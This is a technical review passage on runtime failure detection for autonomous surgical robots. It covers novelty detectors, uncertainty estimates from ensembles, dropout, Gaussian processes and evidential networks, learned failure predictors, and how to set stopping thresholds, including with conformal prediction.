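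A drone experiment compared the performance test with two detectors based on the network's output. In one simulated setting, the obstacles were arranged differently, but the drone's average performance was almost the same as in training. The softmax detector flagged 100% of the test sets from this setting and a detector using the largest raw score flagged 98.6%, while the performance test flagged 0.1%. The performance test did detect a strong wind from a fan, which didn't appear in the drone's depth images. When the researchers narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, the test's evidence after ten flights fell short of the 95% level.

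This test is very slow when injuries are rare. Suppose the bound for the gallbladder robot is 1% and the true risk at the referral centre is 2.08%. The formula would need about 13,800 operations before the expected injury rate exceeded the test's threshold, by which time about 287 patients would have been injured. An exact test for rare events would do better, but would still need 800 or 900 operations for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Establishing the 1% bound in the first place, using Farid and colleagues' formula, would take more than a million training operations for a robot that averaged 0.68% in training.

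A graded cost provides information sooner, because the drone's cost rises as it nears an obstacle, even if it doesn't crash. A surgical version could rise as a clip nears the common bile duct. But if software measures the gap and has mislabelled the ducts, the cost will be misleadingly low. The test also can't detect anything until the robot performs badly, so it is best run on animal tissue or a physical model before a hospital uses a new clip applier on patients.

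### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Even a perfect novelty detector can be a poor safety check. Suppose a robot labels ducts in 1,000 scenes, 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar. It mislabels 2% of the familiar scenes (19) and 20% of the unfamiliar ones (10). A detector that flags exactly the 50 unfamiliar scenes has an AUROC of 1 for novelty, but it catches only 10 of the 29 errors and flags 40 scenes that the robot labelled correctly.

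Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this objection in general terms in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, which they call *out of model scope*, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They also argue that novelty has no clear boundary. In their example, brightening a set of photographs in three steps lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone who calls the first step out of distribution will reject a set in which four out of five predictions are right. Across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset, they found that good novelty detection could give a false impression of safety, and that the best novelty detector wasn't reliably the best at catching errors.

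*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and notes that training sets usually contain images the network gets wrong. A monitor fitted to the whole set learns to accept those errors as normal. Guérin and colleagues built better monitors by removing the misclassified images before fitting.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors don't measure novelty. A network learns only the features it needs for its task. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task didn't require a feature that separates dogs from cats. Similarly, a network that distinguishes ducts from arteries may have no feature for where one duct joins another. Output scores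 have a different weakness, since they can show low confidence on a familiar but ambiguous image and high confidence on an unfamiliar one.

Larger networks trained on more varied images reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues found that even with a very large network, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples couldn't fully separate their features in a difficult test. Training on unfamiliar examples improved detection in most of their tests with new kinds of object, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images. A hospital with a new camera may do better to train the network to cope with the new images than to flag them all.

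Dario and colleagues reply to the first objection by keeping both kinds of check and adding the list of operating conditions. A list misses errors within the permitted conditions, a novelty detector misses errors on familiar inputs, and an error monitor catches some of these errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the network for the internal features that its answer normally depends on, and discarding the answer if they are absent. For a clip, this might mean rejecting the label "cystic duct" if the network has found no feature for a tube entering the gallbladder. The paper's proposal is for aircraft finding a runway, so someone would have to identify the corresponding features for ducts before using it in surgery.

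A practical reason to keep novelty checks is that developers can test an error monitor only on errors they have collected, and its results may not carry over to a kind of failure nobody has recorded. A novelty detector might still flag the input in such a case, although its detection rate there is also unknown.

For the gallbladder robot, the error standard suits the labelling network, because an expert can check whether a duct has the right label. It doesn't transfer directly to the risk estimate. If the model estimates a 0.68% risk of injury and the patient is unharmed, the estimate could still have been far too low, and an injury wouldn't prove it wrong either. A developer can count the mislabelled ducts that a detector catches. To find out whether the detector also removes bad risk estimates, the developer has to compare predicted and observed injuries among the proposals it passes, which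 again takes thousands of operations.

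## Measuring how uncertain the risk estimate is

An OOD detector scores the scene but doesn't give a margin of error for the 0.68% risk estimate. Several methods replace the single estimate with a range of plausible risks. They differ considerably in how much computation they need, and each can produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

### Deep ensembles and the variance split

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same job, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The networks give similar estimates where past cases are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same outcomes, but may differ where cases are scarce, because training doesn't force them to agree. The system averages their estimates and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks need about five times the computing of one, both in training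 and for every estimate during the operation. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses such disagreement in a simulator to decide when to return control to the surgeon.

Suppose five models score the same clip and return risks of 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 4.4%. The mean is 1.2%. Write p_k for the estimate of model k, p̄ for the mean and K for the number of models. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome then splits exactly into two parts:

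p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σ p_k(1 − p_k) + (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)².

The left side is the total variance. The first sum is the aleatoric part, the chance variation that would remain if each model's estimate were correct. The second is the epistemic part, the variance between the models. For the five estimates,

0.011856 = 0.011600 + 0.000256,

so disagreement makes up only about 2% of the total. A developer who looked at that share alone would conclude that the models agree, although one of them puts the risk eleven times as high as the middle estimate.

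The share is small because the outcome is rare. If M is the highest of the estimates, the epistemic part can't exceed p̄(M − p̄), and dividing by the total gives

epistemic share ≤ (M − p̄) / (1 − p̄) ≤ M.

When no model puts the risk above 5%, disagreement between the models accounts for at most 5% of the variance, so an alarm set to go off at a 20% share would never go off for these clips.

Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, has a similar weakness. The entropy of the averaged prediction depends only on p̄, so these five models score 0.065, as they would if all five had returned 1.2%. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way to split entropy, which is to subtract the models' average entropy from the total. Here that leaves 0.008 for disagreement, which is 12% of the total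 but still looks negligible beside the maximum of 0.693, the entropy of a coin toss.

Two other figures do show the problem. The highest estimate, 4.4%, is more than four times the gate's threshold. The standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.0, compared with 0.18 for the four lower estimates alone. Log-odds suit rare harms because they reflect the large proportional change from 0.4% to 4.4%, whereas the variance is based on the difference of four percentage points.

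The mean gives some protection, since 1.2% fails a 1% gate. But if the fifth model had returned 3.0%, the mean would have been 0.92% and the clip would have passed. Using the highest estimate instead would stop the clip in both cases, but it would also stop more safe clips. The highest of five noisy estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the lowest of 20 candidate clips' estimates tends to be too low.

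### Five models that agree and are wrong

Suppose all five networks return 0.4%, so the disagreement is zero by every measure above. If the training hospitals had no patients with the variant duct junction, each network would have learned the 0.4% risk of the usual anatomy. The variant looks the same on the video, so all five would return 0.4% for a patient whose true risk is 6%. Using fifty networks instead of five would not help. Training each one on a different hospital's records might, but only if some of those hospitals had treated patients with the variant.

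Some training methods also reduce disagreement directly. Tchokponhoue and colleagues combine five pathology networks and reward each one during training for matching the others' predictions. They prove that the measured epistemic uncertainty is at most (K − 1)/K² times the penalty for mismatch, so training that lowers the penalty also lowers this upper bound. They describe this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, but the method adds no new slides to the training set, so the networks have no more information about rare tissue than before. Their results do support using the total entropy, which flagged error-prone slides more reliably than standard methods did, including on unfamiliar data. Developers who use disagreement as a warning should be wary of training methods that reduce it.

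### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves this switching on during use. The system runs the same scene through the network T times, gets a slightly different risk p_t each time, and calculates the spread:

variance = (1/T) Σ (p_t − p̄)².

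This takes only one trained network, but the repeated runs are slow. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 runs, and even 20 runs take more computation per estimate than running five separate networks. Using dropout only in the last layer saves time because only that layer has to be rerun, but the spread then can't reflect uncertainty about the features from earlier layers, such as whether the network has found the right duct. The same paper notes that results depend on where the dropout layers are placed, and that the method tends to mark large regions of an image as somewhat uncertain without locating the errors.

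Switching off units can also make the output itself worse. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on animal tissue in which doing so left the robot unable to complete even familiar tasks.

The size of the spread depends heavily on the method. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) measured a mean epistemic uncertainty of 0.002 with dropout, 0.013 with an ensemble and 0.019 with both together, although the lack of relevant data was the same in all three cases. A developer who switches methods therefore has to choose a new cut-off.

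### Gaussian processes and distance-aware layers

A *Gaussian process* makes predictions from the similarity between cases. The developer chooses a function k(x, x′) that is large when two cases are alike and falls towards zero as they differ. With X for the training cases, σ² for the noise in their outcomes and I for the identity matrix, the variance of a prediction for a new case x is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

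The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much similar past cases reduce it. In a scene unlike any past case, k(x, X) is close to zero, so nearly all the initial uncertainty remains. When the outcome is whether an injury occurs, the process models the log-odds and the calculation must be approximated, but the principle is the same.

This spread can be used to adjust the risk estimate as well as being reported with it. For a clip whose central estimate is 0.68%, the risk averaged over the whole distribution is about 1.1% if the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and about 8% if the standard deviation is 3. A gate that uses the averaged risk therefore becomes harder to pass when there is less evidence, whereas one that uses a ReLU network's estimate alone can become easier to pass far from the training data.

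The exact calculation becomes impractical with large archives because the computation needed for training grows with the cube of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases need about a thousand times the computation. The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), one of the methods in Tchokponhoue and colleagues' comparison, instead places an approximate Gaussian process at the end of an ordinary network. It also limits how far the network's layers can distort distances, so that very different scenes are less likely to end up with similar features. SNGP needs only one run per estimate, so it uses much less computation during an operation than an ensemble does.

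Both versions depend on measuring similarity correctly, so a variant duct that looks ordinary on video still gets a narrow spread. The variance formula also has no term for how surgeons chose their cases, so the 300 clips that surgeons judged safe in dense scar tissue would narrow the spread for the next scarred patient as much as 300 clips placed at random.

### Evidential networks

An *evidential network* produces its own measure of support in a single run. For a yes-or-no harm, it outputs two amounts of evidence, a for injury and b for no injury, neither of which can be negative. In the usual form,

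risk = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (a + b + 2).

With no evidence, the estimated risk is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) uses this approach for eye disease and notes that it avoids the repeated sampling other methods need.

For a rare harm, the two formulas closely tie the uncertainty to the risk estimate. To return a risk of 0.68%, the network has to output at least 145 units of evidence for no injury, even if it outputs none for injury. The uncertainty is then at most 1.4%. The uncertainty can never exceed twice the estimated risk, so no clip that passes a 1% gate can have an uncertainty above 2%, and a separate alarm for high uncertainty would add almost nothing. The protection has to come from the risk estimate, which rises towards 50% if the network outputs less evidence for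 unfamiliar scenes.

The evidence is a learned output, not a count of similar patients. Nothing in the formulas forces it to fall for unfamiliar scenes, so a network can return 145 units for a scene unlike any in its training data. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) adds dropout to an evidential network to improve detection of noisy and unfamiliar data, but leaves to future work datasets in which some outcomes are much rarer than others. Data on bile duct injuries have this imbalance, because the injuries occur in one in 200 patients or fewer.

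### Is the spread still useful when conditions change?

A spread remains informative under shift if the model's errors stay concentrated where the spread is wide. To test this, a team can discard the most uncertain cases and check whether the error rate among the rest falls, first at familiar hospitals and then at new ones. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets up such a test with tissue slides from five Dutch centres. The familiar data come from three centres that use the same make of scanner, and the shifted data come from two that use different makes. A surgical team could set up the same test with familiar data from one make of camera and shifted data from others.

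Ensembles have the best record on medical images. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cites a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that ensembles are better calibrated than single networks. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested many ways of detecting bad outlines on several sets of three-dimensional scans. The overlap between the outlines drawn by different networks in an ensemble was consistently the best signal. This result is encouraging for the gallbladder robot's labelling network, because five outlines of the cystic duct that barely overlap are a good reason to stop, but it is less informative about the risk estimate.

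Researchers also doubt whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be cleanly separated in practice. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes recent concerns about how well the entropy split works on complex medical data.

The most detailed surgical results are less favourable to ensembles. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on four tasks. Two were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used a real da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue (pulling tissue aside and inserting a shunt). The robot was controlled by a *policy*, which is learned software that turns camera images into movements. The team collected 320 failed attempts, covering 20 kinds of failure, and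 80 successful ones.

Their own detector uses a *world model*, which learns from successful demonstrations how the image should change after a given movement. It raises an alarm when the model assigns a low probability to the actual change. An input-based detector scores the robot's observations without using its movements, and an ensemble detector tracks changes in the disagreement among three policies. The table gives the number of failures each detector caught, using the robot's wrist camera for the first two.

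| Failure | World model | Input-based detector | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Needle held insecurely | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Blood over the cameras, needle task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar starting position, needle task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Needle slipping in the grasp | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
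| Stray needle near the tissue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Frozen camera picture | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| *All 320 failures* | 95.6% | 61.9% | 32.2% |
| *False alarms in 80 successes* | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The ensemble caught nearly every dropped needle but none of the failures with simulated blood over the cameras during the same task. Developers hope an ensemble will disagree on unfamiliar inputs like blood on the lens. The models in this ensemble disagreed about movements rather than injury risk, so the percentages don't carry over to a risk model, but the result is still a clear reason not to use an ensemble as the only check for unfamiliar scenes.

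The spread of the world model's own forecasts was an even worse signal, detecting 4.1% of failures from the wrist camera. The same model detected 95.6% when the researchers scored what actually happened. A forecast with little spread can still be wrong, and comparing it with the result reveals the error.

That comparison needs a result, so it can only be made after the movement has begun. On average, failures were detected just under a second after they started. This may be soon enough to stop a robot from pulling tissue too hard but too late if a clip has already closed. A clip that closes normally across the common bile duct might also look like any successful clip. The score also depended strongly on the camera, and detection fell to 46.2% with a fixed one. One person supplied all the demonstrations, and Huang, Cai and colleagues say that work on animal or living tissue would require larger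 and more varied datasets.

### Predicting a robot's failure from its internal features

Another approach trains a small network to predict directly whether the robot will fail. *SAFE* (2025) does this for general-purpose robots that follow written instructions. At each step, the network takes the features from the last layer of the robot's policy and returns a failure score. It learns from recordings of whole attempts, each labeled "succeeded" or "failed", so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

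The researchers trained the detector on some household tasks and tested it on others. The table gives the average AUROC in simulation for the detector and three alternatives. The two distance methods measure whether the features are closer to those of past successes or past failures. The action-spread method samples ten possible movements from the policy and measures how much they differ.

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
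|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier steps | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Action spread | 0.713 | 0.708 |

On familiar tasks, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly as good as SAFE, but its performance dropped much more on new ones. In one of the four test settings, its score fell from 0.884 to 0.528, barely better than chance. Action spread was weaker on familiar tasks but hardly changed on new ones. It was also much slower than SAFE, which added less than a millisecond. Producing ten movements made one policy take 1.5 times as long and another 2.2 times as long.

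An AUROC of 0.78 means that about 22% of the time, the score ranks a randomly chosen success as riskier than a randomly chosen failure. Warnings can also come too late. *SafeLoop* (2026) found that SAFE anticipated hazards involving the robot's body, but its score for hazards involving objects often rose only after the robot had dropped something.

The method does even worse when the surroundings change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE's approach on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures that get flagged. Averaged over a range of thresholds, SAFE scored 0.41 with one policy and 0.75 with another, while flagging every attempt would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training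 and calibration data raised its scores to 0.54 and 0.81, so it beat constant flagging with the second policy but not the first. Constant flagging scores well when failures are common and would make a surgical robot useless, but the comparison shows how little a detector may add once conditions change.

SAFE also needs recorded failures, which surgeons can't produce on request. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* by training only on successes. Their system, FAIL-Detect, includes the input-based detector that Huang, Cai and colleagues adapted. In this detector, a network learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random values that follow a bell curve centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values unusually far from zero, and the squared distance is the score. This score was the most consistent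 of the nine tested, two of which came from evidential networks. It took about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, while a method that compared 256 possible movements took 1.45 seconds.

Across the tasks, the best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a real robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. When the researchers crumpled the towel, added an unfamiliar spatula or changed the towel's colour, most of the detectors flagged too many attempts at the thresholds from the original setting, and some flagged nearly every attempt. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A surgical version might likewise track the jaws of the clip applier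 but not the duct between them.

The detectors' success at household manipulation doesn't show that they would work on tissue. A dropped pot is visible at once, and the SAFE team could collect 30 failures for each of its 13 real-robot tasks. A bile duct injury may not be discovered until days after the operation, and researchers can't deliberately injure patients to collect examples. These detectors also learn from task outcomes, so if a firm clip on the wrong duct is recorded as a success, they will learn to classify it as one.

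### Combining the checks

The results above favour using several signals. An input-based detector can reject a blood-covered image before the risk model runs. The ensemble can then supply its mean estimate, its highest estimate and its spread in log-odds. A failure predictor can monitor the movement itself. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) predict failure earlier by forecasting the features that a proposed action would lead to and estimating the risk of failure from them. They pair this forecast with a detector that checks the current scene, and report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots.

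Suppose that the gate stops if any of three checks raises a flag, and that on their own they miss 40%, 50% and 40% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%.

If one failure in ten has a cause that none of the three checks can detect, such as an anatomical variant that looks normal on video, the checks together miss about 14% of failures, even if each check's own miss rate stays the same. Tuning the thresholds to catch the other failures cannot bring this below 10%. If each check wrongly flags 3% of safe clips and these errors are independent, the gate stops about 9% of safe clips, nearly the sum of the three rates.

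Huang, Cai and colleagues measured how much one such pair helps. With the fixed camera, the world model caught 46.2% of failures and the input-based detector caught 47.2%. A rule that stopped on either alarm caught 64.1%. It would have caught about 72% if the two detectors' misses were independent, but the input-based detector caught only 33% of the failures that the world model missed. The comparison is approximate because the researchers scored the pair only at moments when both detectors had an output.

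Their counts also allow a rough estimate for an untested pair, the input-based detector on the wrist camera and the ensemble. Together these would have caught between 68% and 75% of the failures, compared with 62% for the input-based detector alone, but false alarms would have doubled from 2.5% to 5%. The ensemble would have helped most with dropped and insecurely held needles. The pair would have caught none of the 20 cases in which the ring drifted sideways in the simulated task, and at most one of the ten frozen cameras. For frozen cameras, a simple program that checks whether successive frames are identical would be a better addition than another learned detector.

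Checks are more likely to have independent errors when they use different information. Smoke in the video, for example, doesn't affect a force sensor's contact measurements or a check of equipment serial numbers against an approved list. An input-based detector, an ensemble and a failure predictor may all use the same video, and perhaps the same features, so they may well fail together.

A new check should be measured by the share it catches of the failures that existing checks miss. Estimating this share takes many failures. With the wrist camera, Huang, Cai and colleagues' world model missed only 14 of 320 staged and natural failures, and adding the input-based detector caught five of those 14. That is 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%, so the second detector could catch most of the failures the first one misses or only a small share of them.

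## Setting the threshold for stopping

Each of these checks produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the robot stops. A lower cut-off misses fewer failures but interrupts more proposals that would have succeeded. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) points out that even unlimited data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because some safe and unsafe cases get the same score.

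### What a missed failure and a needless stop cost

Write π for the share of proposals that would fail, m(t) for the share of those failures that the gate misses at threshold t, and a(t) for the share of successful proposals that it interrupts. The average cost per proposal is

cost(t) = π × m(t) × C_miss + (1 − π) × a(t) × C_stop.

C_stop is the cost of a false alarm. C_miss should be the cost of missing a failure minus the cost of catching it, since the surgeon still has to deal with the duct after a correct flag.

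If C_stop were zero, the best gate would stop everything. But a needless interruption can hurt a patient. It may lengthen the anaesthesia, or take the surgeon's attention away from bleeding elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues, who tested a robot that asks for help with soft tissue, count both kinds of error in failures and minimise

missed failures + P(failure | false alarm) × false alarms,

where the probability is the chance that the distraction causes a failure somewhere else, perhaps with another patient. They don't estimate it, although the choice of threshold can depend on it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed clips would injure the patient, and a team is choosing between two settings:

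| Setting | Injuries missed | Safe clips interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 495 |
| Strict | 5 | 2,970 |

The strict setting prevents 15 more injuries and causes 2,475 more interruptions. If more than one in 165 of those interruptions led to an equally serious injury, the lenient setting would be safer.

For a single clip with risk p, stopping is the cheaper choice when

p > C_stop / (C_miss + C_stop).

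A 1% threshold therefore implies that an injury is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. A team that thinks it is 999 times as bad should use 0.1%. But the formula applies to the true risk. With Model B, the invented model that underestimated every risk fourfold, a 1% threshold allows clips with a true risk of up to 4%. That limit would be right only if an injury were 24 times as bad as a needless stop.

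### When unfamiliar cases are rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose 2% of proposals are unfamiliar, and an OOD detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. Of 10,000 proposals, 200 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar ones. Only 190 of the 680 flags, or 28%, are correct, even though both of the detector's error rates are 5%. Changing one number at a time gives:

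| Change | Flags per 10,000 proposals | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 680 | 28% |
| Detector flags every unfamiliar proposal | 690 | 29% |
| Detector flags only 1% of familiar proposals | 288 | 66% |
| Only 0.2% of proposals are unfamiliar | 518 | 4% |

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because nearly all the wrong flags come from the much larger familiar group.

These percentages also overstate how useful the detector is, since an unfamiliar proposal may still succeed. In an earlier example, a robot mislabelled 20% of unfamiliar scenes and 2% of familiar ones. At those rates, about 48 of the 680 flags (7%) would be for a mislabelled duct. A surgeon who finds nothing wrong in 13 of every 14 flagged cases may well stop checking them carefully.

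### Two hundred checks in one operation

A rate that sounds low for one check can be intolerable over a whole operation. If the system makes 200 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%.

To get this down to 10%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

Real checks aren't independent, because successive video frames show almost the same scene. Suppose each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so they come in runs of about ten. The average is still two false flags per operation, but only about 19% of operations have any.

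A common remedy is to require a flag to persist, but how much this helps depends on the same correlation between checks. If the gate stops only after three flags in a row, independent false alarms interrupt about one operation in 5,000. If false alarms come in runs averaging ten checks, the share of operations interrupted drops only from 19% to about 15%, because most runs last longer than three checks. A smear on the lens, for example, persists just as a real problem does. The rule also delays every correct stop by two checks, which may be harmless while the robot holds the clip applier still but could be too long once the jaws are closing.

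A more dependable remedy is to treat the whole operation as one case. The team records the highest score in each of, say, 99 uneventful operations and sets the threshold at the 90th of these scores in ascending order. If the next uneventful operation comes from the same source, it has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm, no matter how strongly its checks are correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile of such maximum scores, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a similar limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run.

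*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that setting a separate threshold for each moment makes the detector more sensitive but gives more false alarms if the thresholds treat each step independently. The paper's method stops the robot only when two detectors both signal a failure, one based on the robot's observations and one on its actions. This caught 91% of failures. Stopping when either detector signalled caught all of them but very often raised false alarms. Requiring both signals works less well if the detectors miss different failures. If one detector missed 40% of failures and the other independently missed 50%, requiring both to signal would miss 70%.

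### A soft-tissue robot that asks for help

Thompson and colleagues give the clearest example of a threshold set and tested on real tissue. They had the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, pull pieces of chicken and beef into a required shape. A depth camera recorded the tissue's current shape as a point cloud. A network computed the gripper's next movement from the current shape, the required shape and the grasping point. This cycle repeated until the computed movement was almost zero.

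The team trained an ensemble of five such networks on 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box. To get physically possible goals, a person first moved the tissue by remote control, recorded its shape and reset the tissue. The robot then had to reproduce that shape.

The ensemble succeeded in all 20 trials on familiar tasks with chicken muscle, but in only one of 15 on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar tasks involved a poor grasping point, an unfamiliar tissue shape, or several movements in sequence, such as lifting an edge and folding it over. The robot therefore needed a way to recognise such cases early.

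#### The change in disagreement

The obvious signal was how much the five networks disagreed about the movement. In 30 calibration trials, a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, this was a poor guide. The team compared successes and failures using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. It was 0.357 for disagreement about position and 0.507 for rotation. The change in disagreement between the first two steps did far better, with divergences of 3.107 and 4.078. The signal is

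u(1) = variance at step 1 − variance at step 0,

calculated separately for position and rotation. Disagreement tended to fall more sharply in trials that went on to succeed.

Thompson and colleagues report this pattern but do not test its cause. A likely explanation is that the level of variance also reflects factors largely unrelated to failure, such as how far the tissue has to move. Suppose a large but easy movement starts with a variance of 1.0, which falls to 0.4 as the tissue begins to take the right shape, while a small movement with a bad grasp starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.45. The easy task looks worse by initial variance, but the bad grasp looks worse by the change, because its variance falls by only 0.05 rather than 0.6. Measuring each task against its own starting variance removes much of the difference between tasks.

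The formula needs predictions from two successive steps, so the robot apparently must move once before it can calculate the signal. That is acceptable for a gentle pull on tissue, and the gallbladder robot could calculate the signal after a first movement towards the duct.

#### Forty test trials

The team used the calibration trials to set thresholds of −0.310 for position and −0.487 for rotation. If the variance didn't fall by at least that much, the robot asked for help and a person finished the task by remote control. The team then ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, without changing the thresholds for the beef. The robot would have failed 21 of the 40 without help.

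| Basis for asking | Failures missed, of 21 | Successes interrupted, of 19 | Trials with no request, of 40 | Trials that succeeded, with or without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 4 | 17 | 38 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 | 13 | 38 |
| Either | 1 | 9 | 11 | 39 |

The positional threshold missed 9.5% of failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 30%. It interrupted 21% of successes, with an interval from 6% to 46%. Forty trials are enough to show that the signal is useful on this task, but a hospital couldn't rely on a miss rate that might be as high as 30%.

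Thompson and colleagues report a success rate of 95% for the system, against 47.5% for the robot alone. The 95% includes 23 trials that a person finished, and in four of those the robot didn't need help. A robot that asked for help every time would probably have scored 100%, so the success rate has to be read alongside how often the robot asked. They also report that 78.9% of trials were autonomous, but that figure covers only the 19 trials in which the robot needed no help, 15 of which ran without a request. Of all 40 trials, 17 (42.5%) ran without a request, and two of those failed.

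Using both thresholds caught one more failure than using the position threshold alone, but interrupted five more successes. By the team's formula, that is worthwhile only if fewer than one in five needless requests causes a failure elsewhere. Because the two options differ by only one caught failure, chance could easily reverse the comparison.

The test also had an unusually high failure rate, so a larger share of the robot's requests for help were justified than would be in practice. With the positional threshold, 19 of 23 requests (83%) were justified. If only 2% of tasks would fail and the detector kept the same error rates, the robot would ask for help in about 22% of tasks, and about 8% of its requests would be justified.

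#### The same thresholds on a two-armed task

The team then tried the thresholds on a two-arm task, in which a person controlled the left arm throughout and the ensemble controlled the right. In ten trials, the positional threshold led to seven requests for help when only one was needed. The rotational threshold led to one request, in a trial where help was needed. Every trial succeeded.

On the one-armed task, the rotation threshold had caused twice as many false alarms as the position threshold, so a developer relying on those results would have chosen the wrong one. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the rotation threshold transferred and that the position threshold would need recalibrating. However, the rotation result is based on a single failure, which the threshold caught, and one case is almost no evidence about the miss rate.

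Thompson, Jordan and colleagues (2025) report in *Agreement Volatility*, a follow-up on the same robot, that a new measure of uncertainty reduced reliance on human help by 10% compared with variance alone.

### Conformal prediction

Thompson and colleagues chose their thresholds from error rates in the calibration trials, which gives no guarantee for the next trial. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with such a guarantee, without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution.

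Suppose a team has scores from 19 recorded failures. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking. Setting the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores therefore misses the next failure with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%. With N failures, the smallest miss rate that this method can enforce without stopping everything is

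1 / (N + 1).

Setting a threshold with a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 past failures. The ranking argument requires the old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition.

The guarantee holds for any detector, however bad. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that predicts whether a robot's grasp of a synthetic object will succeed. With a target miss rate of 5%, they measured a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced the network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but only because the system raised an alarm on 90 to 95% of the good grasps. A developer who advertises a conformal miss rate should publish the false-alarm rate with it.

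#### What the guarantee averages over

Nineteen failures support a miss rate of 5% only as an average over all the sets of 19 failures that the team might have collected. The actual miss rate depends on which set it got. For continuous scores, the chance that the actual rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. To be 95% confident that the threshold misses no more than 5% of failures, the team would need 59 failures, all of them flagged, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

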